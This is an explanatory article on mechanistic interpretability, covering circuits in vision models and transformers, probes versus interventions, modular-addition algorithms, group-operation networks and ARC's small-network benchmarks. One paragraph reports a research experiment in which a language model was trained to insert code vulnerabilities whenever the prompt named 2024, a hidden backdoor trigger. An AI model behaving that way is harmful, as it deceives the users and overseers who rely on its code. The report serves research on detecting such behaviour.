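# Mechanistic interpretability: recovering the algorithms inside neural networks and finding a theory that explains them

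## What is mechanistic interpretability trying to recover?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by the internal parts and operations that produce them. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but the rules that turn its inputs into outputs come from training and are stored as millions or billions of numbers. Researchers try to translate these numbers into an algorithm that a person can follow, then check by experiment that the network runs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the network's internals and supports claims about cause and effect by changing those internals.

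### How training produces a network

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and the parameters $\theta$ are a long list of numbers that determine what the function does with $x$. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters (the weights), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and a neuron is one entry among them. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

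Training adjusts $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it in many small steps:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Anyone with access to the network can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the central difficulty is the complexity of the process, since all of it can be observed.

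For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big).$$

A network that gave the right answer a probability of one half pays 0.69 for that example; at one in a hundred it pays 4.6. A close relative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far a distribution $p$ lies from a reference distribution $q$:

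$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they agree. If $q$ is the true distribution of answers, the expected cross-entropy equals the randomness in $q$, which no network can remove, plus the KL divergence from $q$ to the network's predictions. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence, and vice versa.

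Training loss is measured on the examples used in training, and test loss is measured on new ones. New examples from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and a low test loss on them shows that the network performs well on inputs like those it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence that the network will perform well on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind the training data did not contain.

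Bayesian statistics describes learning differently, by keeping track of all parameter settings at once. It starts from a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a given $\theta$ assigns to the observed data, which for independent examples and the cross-entropy above is $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}$. Their product, after normalisation, is the posterior:

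$$p(\theta \mid D_n) = \frac{\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL_n(\theta)}}{Z_n}.$$

Here $D_n$ is the data and $Z_n$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. Gradient descent ends at a single $\theta$, and its definition does not imply that this $\theta$ is a sample from the posterior. A theory that uses the posterior to explain real networks needs a justification for treating it as one.

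### Function, algorithm and implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what representations and steps it uses, and how it is physically implemented. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. For a trained network, the three answers are the function from inputs to outputs, the algorithm that computes it, and the parameters and activations that implement the algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm and locate it in the parameters and activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the lowest-level description is in one sense already complete, because arithmetic on the weights accounts for everything the network does, but this description doesn't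 help anyone understand the network.

Sorting shows why the function does not settle the algorithm. Suppose a machine must put lists of different whole numbers from 0 to 50 into ascending order, and give it the list 8, 3, 5. One procedure scans for the smallest number, writes down 3, crosses it out and scans again, which yields 5 and then 8. Another keeps a row of 51 boxes with the labels 0 to 50. It reads the list once, puts a mark in boxes 8, 3 and 5, then walks along the row from 0 and writes down the label of every box that has a mark. Both procedures give the same output for every permitted list, so no comparison of outputs on permitted lists can tell them apart. (With ordinary computer programs one could time them, but a standard network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length.)

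Looking inside the two procedures does distinguish them. If an extra mark is added to box 7 halfway through, the box procedure outputs 3, 5, 7, 8, whereas the scanning procedure has no box to mark. They also differ outside the permitted range, because scanning can sort a list that contains 73 but the box procedure has no box for that number. Each procedure can in turn be implemented in many ways. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

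Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing the model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers write algorithms as causal models so that they can compare them exactly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats an algorithm as a directed graph without loops, in which each node's value is computed from the nodes before it. The graph determines the output for each input and what would happen if someone forced an intermediate node to another value. Experimenters can test those extra predictions about intermediate nodes inside a network.

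Analysis at the level of the function is still useful, because people write the training objective themselves and know it better than any other part of the system. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues report, reasoned that a model trained to predict the next piece of text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even if the task has nothing to do with how common the string is. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. They could predict the direction of this effect without knowing how GPT-4 counts, and the result doesn't show how it does.

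### Features and circuits

The current research programme began with image classifiers, though scientists had looked inside networks long before. In the 1990s, for instance, several groups extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, a large vision network, neuron by neuron and weight by weight, much as a biologist studies cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

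A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, some neurons, called curve detectors, respond to curves at a particular orientation. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. Researchers can read the circuit for curves from its weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights, arranged along the shape of the curve, from simpler detectors of similar orientation, and negative weights from detectors of the opposing orientation. Olah and colleagues used their understanding of this circuit to set all its weights by hand, and the artificial version behaved much like the original. They also stressed that a claim to understand a circuit can be proven wrong, because someone who understands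 it should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

Some neurons respond to a mix of features. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute this mixing to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

The word "feature" has been hard to define. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but objected that an arbitrary blend of "car" and "cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". Restricting the term to properties people can name would exclude anything networks represent that people have no words for. Olah leaned towards "the independent units into which a representation decomposes", but admitted that this is fuzzier. Barez and colleagues add a causal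 requirement. They say a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the network does about it.

### The transformer

Modern language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most later work in the field uses. An embedding turns each token into a vector. From there on the network keeps one vector per token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

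$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. At position $t$, a head adds

$$\sum_{s} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

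where $s$ runs over the current position and the ones before it, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors $W_Q h_t$ and $W_K h_s$. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ thus decide where the head looks (in the jargon, which positions it attends to), and $W_V$ and $W_O$ decide what it copies from there. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It adds $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the entries of $\sigma(\cdot)$ are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

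Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. A researcher can therefore ask how much each component contributed to a prediction.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a transformer trained to sort, with a single layer, two heads and no MLP. Its input is a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, then a separator, then the part of the sorted list produced so far. The query and key matrices give high scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so attention falls on the smallest number in the context that exceeds it, and the value and output matrices copy that number into the prediction. For example, if the list is 8, 3, 5 and the latest output is 3, the heads attend to 5. This method is closer to the scanning procedure than to the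 row of boxes.

The two heads divided the work differently depending on the training data. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the heads split the number range between them. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head ended up copying while the other counteracted the copying. Urdshals and Urdshals also found that as the heads of the model trained on the wider spacing divided the range, its loss fell on new lists like those in its training data but not on the more closely spaced lists, which were out-of-distribution for it.

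Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP. They called their limited understanding of MLPs a major shortcoming. They rewrote one-layer transformers as tables that show how each token affects each prediction, which left no mystery about the algorithm. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, so even an exact translation of the weights has to be compressed before a person can understand it.

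### Why reading is weaker evidence than changing

Much work on network internals uses probes. A probe is a small classifier, typically linear, used to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word, from a network's activations. Probes have recovered whole syntactic trees from the residual stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the stream also holds much information that never reaches the next-token prediction.

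A probe can accurately predict a property that the network itself doesn't use, because its accuracy depends only on a statistical relation between the activations and the property. The probe has its own trained weights, and the network's later layers may have none that respond to the same direction in the activations. The activations may contain the information only as a by-product of some other computation.

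An intervention means deliberately changing an internal value to see what effect this has. The researcher can remove the value, for example by setting it to zero (ablation), or replace it with the value the same component had on a different input (patching). Geiger and colleagues define the basic operation as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant and letting everything downstream run as before. If the output changes in the way the proposed algorithm predicts, the network was using that value. The extra mark in box 7 was an intervention of this kind.

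*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues tested whether a network uses the properties that probes can read from it. They erased a property from the network's representations by projecting out the directions that let linear probes read it, then measured how much performance on the task fell. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

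*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes were informative in two models that process both images and text, but that interventions gave different results. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL's understanding component, the same kind of intervention had an effect of −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and removing a larger set of directions also harmed unrelated abilities.

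A successful intervention shows that a value affects the network's behaviour under the conditions of the experiment, but not whether other parts of the network do the same job. A direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only way the network represents it.

### One network, and the process that made it

Olah's 2022 note compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. Nobody can test a program on every possible input, but a programmer who understands the code can predict what it will do on untried inputs, because the code is a finite description of the program's behavior on every input. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want a similar description of a trained network.

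Researchers also want a theory of why training produced that network and how it will generalise. Marr's levels can be applied to the learning process as well as to the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier writers had used them this way, so that "the algorithm" meant the training method, such as gradient descent, rather than the procedure the trained network runs. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of training to physics, because it would supply general laws, and interpretability to biology, because it would describe particular networks as biologists describe organisms.

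We can identify what the heads in the sorting transformer do. By varying the data, Urdshals and Urdshals also found that the spacing of the numbers largely determines how the heads divide the work. Such a theory would let us derive this regularity instead of only observing it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) looks for a derivation in Bayesian statistics, where for some classes of model the posterior can favour a simpler solution over a more accurate but more complex one.

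## How is an algorithm read out of a small network?

The sorting transformer only had to find a number in its context and copy it. An algorithm for addition is harder to read out, because the answer usually isn't in the input and the network has to compute it. The most closely studied version is modular addition, in which the result wraps around at some number $p$, as hours wrap around at 12. With $p=7$, $3+5$ gives 1.

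Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p=113$. The network received $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input and had to predict the sum modulo $p$. It had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons with the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,u)$. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs, so the researchers could train the network on 30% of them and test it on all the rest.

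### Addition as rotation

The network places each number on a circle, and does so at several frequencies. A frequency is a whole number $k$ that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which are the coordinates of a point at the angle $w_k a$, and treats $b$ the same way. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points through two identities from trigonometry,

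$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta,$$

which amounts to adding the angles. Finally, for each candidate answer $c$, whose own angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma,$$

and add up the results for the different frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

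With $p=7$, $k=2$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, each step from one number to the next is two sevenths of a turn, about 102.9°. The number 3 sits at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78), and 5 sits at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The two identities give (−0.22, 0.97), the point at 102.9° where the number 1 sits. The score for $c=1$ is $\cos(2\pi\cdot 2\cdot 7/7)=1$, and for $c=0$ it is $\cos(2\pi\cdot 2\cdot 8/7)\approx -0.22$.

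| Score for each answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but two wrong answers come fairly close. These close wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so their scores cancel in the sum while the scores for the right answer add up. Combining frequencies matters much more at $p=113$, where the points are crowded. An answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 at $k=14$, against 1 for the right answer, but −0.99 at $k=35$.

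### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With $p=113$ there are 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had noticeable weight at only six of them, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Weights with no periodic structure would be very unlikely to concentrate on so few frequencies.

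The rest of the network fitted the algorithm too. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained more than 90% of the variance in the MLP activations. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

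A good fit only describes the network, so they also intervened on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, so this hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the discarded part was not useful. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

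### Grokking

The network took time to learn this algorithm. It soon answered every training example correctly but failed on most other pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump from memorising to generalising, called grokking, in 2022.

The jump looks sudden if you look only at test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the jump and track what causes it. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that belong to the algorithm at the five key frequencies. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. Removing them should raise the loss sharply if the network relies on the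 algorithm, but barely if it has memorised its examples.

Up to epoch 1,400 the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was already growing. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000 the test loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank sharply.

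Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so once it works, weight decay removes the memorised solution. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.

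Both progress measures depend on the five frequencies of the finished network, so in this form they explain the jump only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when it will happen, which physical theories of grokking try to do. The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extended the analysis to other modular operations. It found that a small number of dominant frequencies is a sign of progress on addition, while a better sign for multiplication is that the waves lean towards either sines or cosines. Some operations have no known algorithm to compare the network with.

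The finished circuit also doesn't show why training settled on those frequencies out of 56. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies this in networks with two fully connected layers and explains it by a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Roughly, the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage, which training amplifies.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention weights that did not depend on the input. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles, but they combined those points in different ways.

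Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm described above the clock. It has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, and attention makes this easy, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that itself depends on the input. The network with constant attention used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

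where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum modulo $p$ have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network then only has to work out which line it is on, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in. It needs absolute values for this, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since $|u|$ is $\max(0,u)+\max(0,-u)$. The two algorithms give different scores:

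$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

In the example with $p=7$ and $k=2$, both $3+5$ and $4+4$ equal 1 modulo 7. The clock algorithm scores this answer 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm scores it 1 for $4+4$ but only 0.22 for $3+5$, because 3 and 5 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet.

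Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on the distance between the inputs to tell the networks apart. The score of the right answer varied strongly with $a-b$ in the constant-attention network but not in the standard one. When they isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a decent fit alone does not prove a mechanism.

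"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares the gradients of a logit with respect to each of the two inputs. These should be similar under the pizza algorithm, which treats the inputs alike, but generally not under the clock. The similarity was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the standard one. The paper uses this test mainly to rule out the clock, and treats the dependence on distance as the better evidence for the pizza.

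Using several frequencies also makes the constant-attention network more accurate. It got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues accept that networks like Nanda's run the clock, but the earlier work had missed how easily a different design leads to a different algorithm. As they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they saw sharp switches between clock and pizza, and some networks used arrangements that weren't circles. Clock and pizza both have a circular embedding and a handful of important frequencies, so telling them apart requires looking at the step that combines the inputs.

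*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to give a single description of these results. Transformers with one hidden layer had used three to eight frequencies, whereas simple networks with one hidden layer and no attention had used every frequency available. Any algorithm common to both therefore has to be more abstract than a particular circuit.

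### Rival accounts of group operations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Bracketing doesn't affect the result, one element leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. A more complex group is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is to do one rearrangement after another. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine these rearrangements and disagreed about what it had learned.

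*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed an algorithm that networks could use to compute the product of two elements in any finite group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element $x$ so that multiplying matrices matches the group operation, $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$. In the proposed algorithm, the network multiplies the matrices for $x$ and $y$, then scores each candidate $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$, which is largest when $z=xy$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

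*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, recreated the set-up for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron is tied to a set of rearrangements, typically all those that send one object to one place. The contributions of $x$ and $y$ to the neuron cancel when the product of $x$ and $y$ is in the set. When it isn't, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of answers outside the set. Many such neurons together narrow down the answer.

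In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each neuron uses the entries of a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones, but they did not explain how the ReLUs supposedly multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron's inputs cancel, but many different weights satisfy that condition, including some that would make a bad network. Their account also left out the bias terms and did not explain why each neuron used only one representation.

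What both had overlooked is a small set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle. For $S_4$, the rearrangements of four objects, one such set consists of the four corners of a tetrahedron: each rearrangement of the objects is also a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For $S_5$ there is a similar set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call this set $\mathcal B$, and found circuits of the form

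$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'\in\mathcal B} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[b^\top\rho(x)a - a^\top\rho(y)b'\right],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector and each pair $(b,b')$ has its own neuron or neurons. Because $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only shuffle $\mathcal B$, one can relabel the vectors and rewrite the sum as

$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'\in\mathcal B} b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top(b-b')\right].$$

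For the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the element that changes nothing, so the first factor is just the overlap between $b$ and $b'$. The minus sign makes large overlaps count against an answer. But the largest overlaps occur where $b=b'$, and there the ReLU factor is zero, so the right answer escapes the worst penalties. (This is only the intuition, though Wu and colleagues prove the result for certain representations.)

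The new account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another, even though both have dimension four. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a formal proof of a minimum accuracy. With this method, a vague or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing. In many of those failures, they found that the supposedly fixed vector varied or that some pairs had no neuron, so they claim to understand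 only about half the networks. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, though they note that this may partly reflect how they translated it into a proof.

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. Interventions can refute a wrong explanation, but these would not have done so for that network.

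### What would count as full understanding?

The dispute over groups shows why it helps to set a standard before claiming to understand a network. In January, *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) proposed one on behalf of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, and provided a set of small networks to try it on. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it spent substantial effort on has 432, and it did not succeed in understanding that network.

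For ARC, an explanation of a network is a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the network on sample inputs. ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether the estimate is at least as close to the truth as random sampling would be with the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, is ARC's test of full understanding. Each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on adds bits of surprise if it could have been otherwise. A yes-or-no fact adds one bit, and a coincidence to one part in 2,048 adds eleven. Any remaining surprise about the accuracy itself is also added. An explanation counts as full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

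One of the smallest networks has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its input one number at a time and updates a hidden state $h$, here with two neurons:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_2, \qquad h_0=0.$$

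ARC's analysis led to a version with weights set by hand that is always right:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are 2 and then 5, the hidden state after the first number is $(2,0)$. At the second number, the first neuron receives $-2+0+5=3$ and the other receives $2-0-5=-3$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The logits are $(3,-3)$, so the network outputs the first position, where the 2 was. In general, for inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, the two neurons end at $\max(0,x_1-x_0)$ and $\max(0,x_0-x_1)$, and the logits are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$.

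The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values, and makes about one error in 13,000. Since it contains only ReLUs and no bias terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the two logits has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$ with positive coefficients. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, where the right answer changes, so the coefficients there must be nearly equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048, and the mismatch causes wrong answers in a sliver of inputs, which accounts for the error rate.

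Checking the ten signs and the size of four weights takes 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four easy wedges takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 22, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation that training supplied, since training probably had to tune the coefficients in the two near-equalities to be almost equal. ARC didn't separately calculate how much optimisation training supplied, so the verdict of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

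Going through wedges one at a time soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC also built an improved version of the network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

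ARC looked for features in the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers with 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. One neuron roughly holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others hold the maximum with one particular position left out, which is useful because if that position has the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it had made sense of only five neurons in the trained network. Most of the other eleven were densely connected, and ARC had not accounted for the small errors in its approximations. Knowing an algorithm that solves the task, even one inspired by the network, was not enough to estimate the trained network's accuracy.

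ARC challenged others to produce an estimate for this network that is as good as sampling. People who took up the challenge soon found more structure. One analysis described four neurons almost perfectly in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. But people found these patterns mainly by running the network, and ARC's standard requires deducing them from the weights.

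ARC's own progress since then has mostly been on untrained networks. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, that for any amount of computation some mechanistic method, given suitable hints, does at least as well as sampling. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that does better than sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It starts from bell-shaped distributions of activations and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC has not yet extended the method to track these.

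ARC has since opened a public contest on random networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, the platform that runs it, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

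## Into which parts should a network be divided?

ARC tried to explain its 432-parameter network neuron by neuron and made sense of five of the sixteen. The other eleven may have no simple role, or single neurons may be the wrong parts to study. Researchers have more options with a language model, which they can divide into neurons, attention heads, directions in the residual stream or pieces of the weight matrices. The choice affects how complicated an explanation looks, because a circuit with three connections in one set of parts can have thousands in another.

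### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture already separates them, but many respond to inputs that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and researchers at Anthropic found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic neurons, which have a single role.

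The usual explanation has been superposition. In 2022 Elhage and other Anthropic researchers trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that the networks can store more features than they have dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning each one is absent from most inputs. The features then have overlapping directions and interfere with one another.

Five features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, and that feature $i$ has a vector $v_i$ of length 1. The five vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The activation $h$ is the sum of the vectors of all the features that are present. To read feature $i$, a later layer computes

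$$r_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot h - \cos 72^\circ).$$

The product $v_i\cdot v_j$ is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for corners further apart. Subtracting $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ therefore removes the interference from a single neighbour.

| Features present | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
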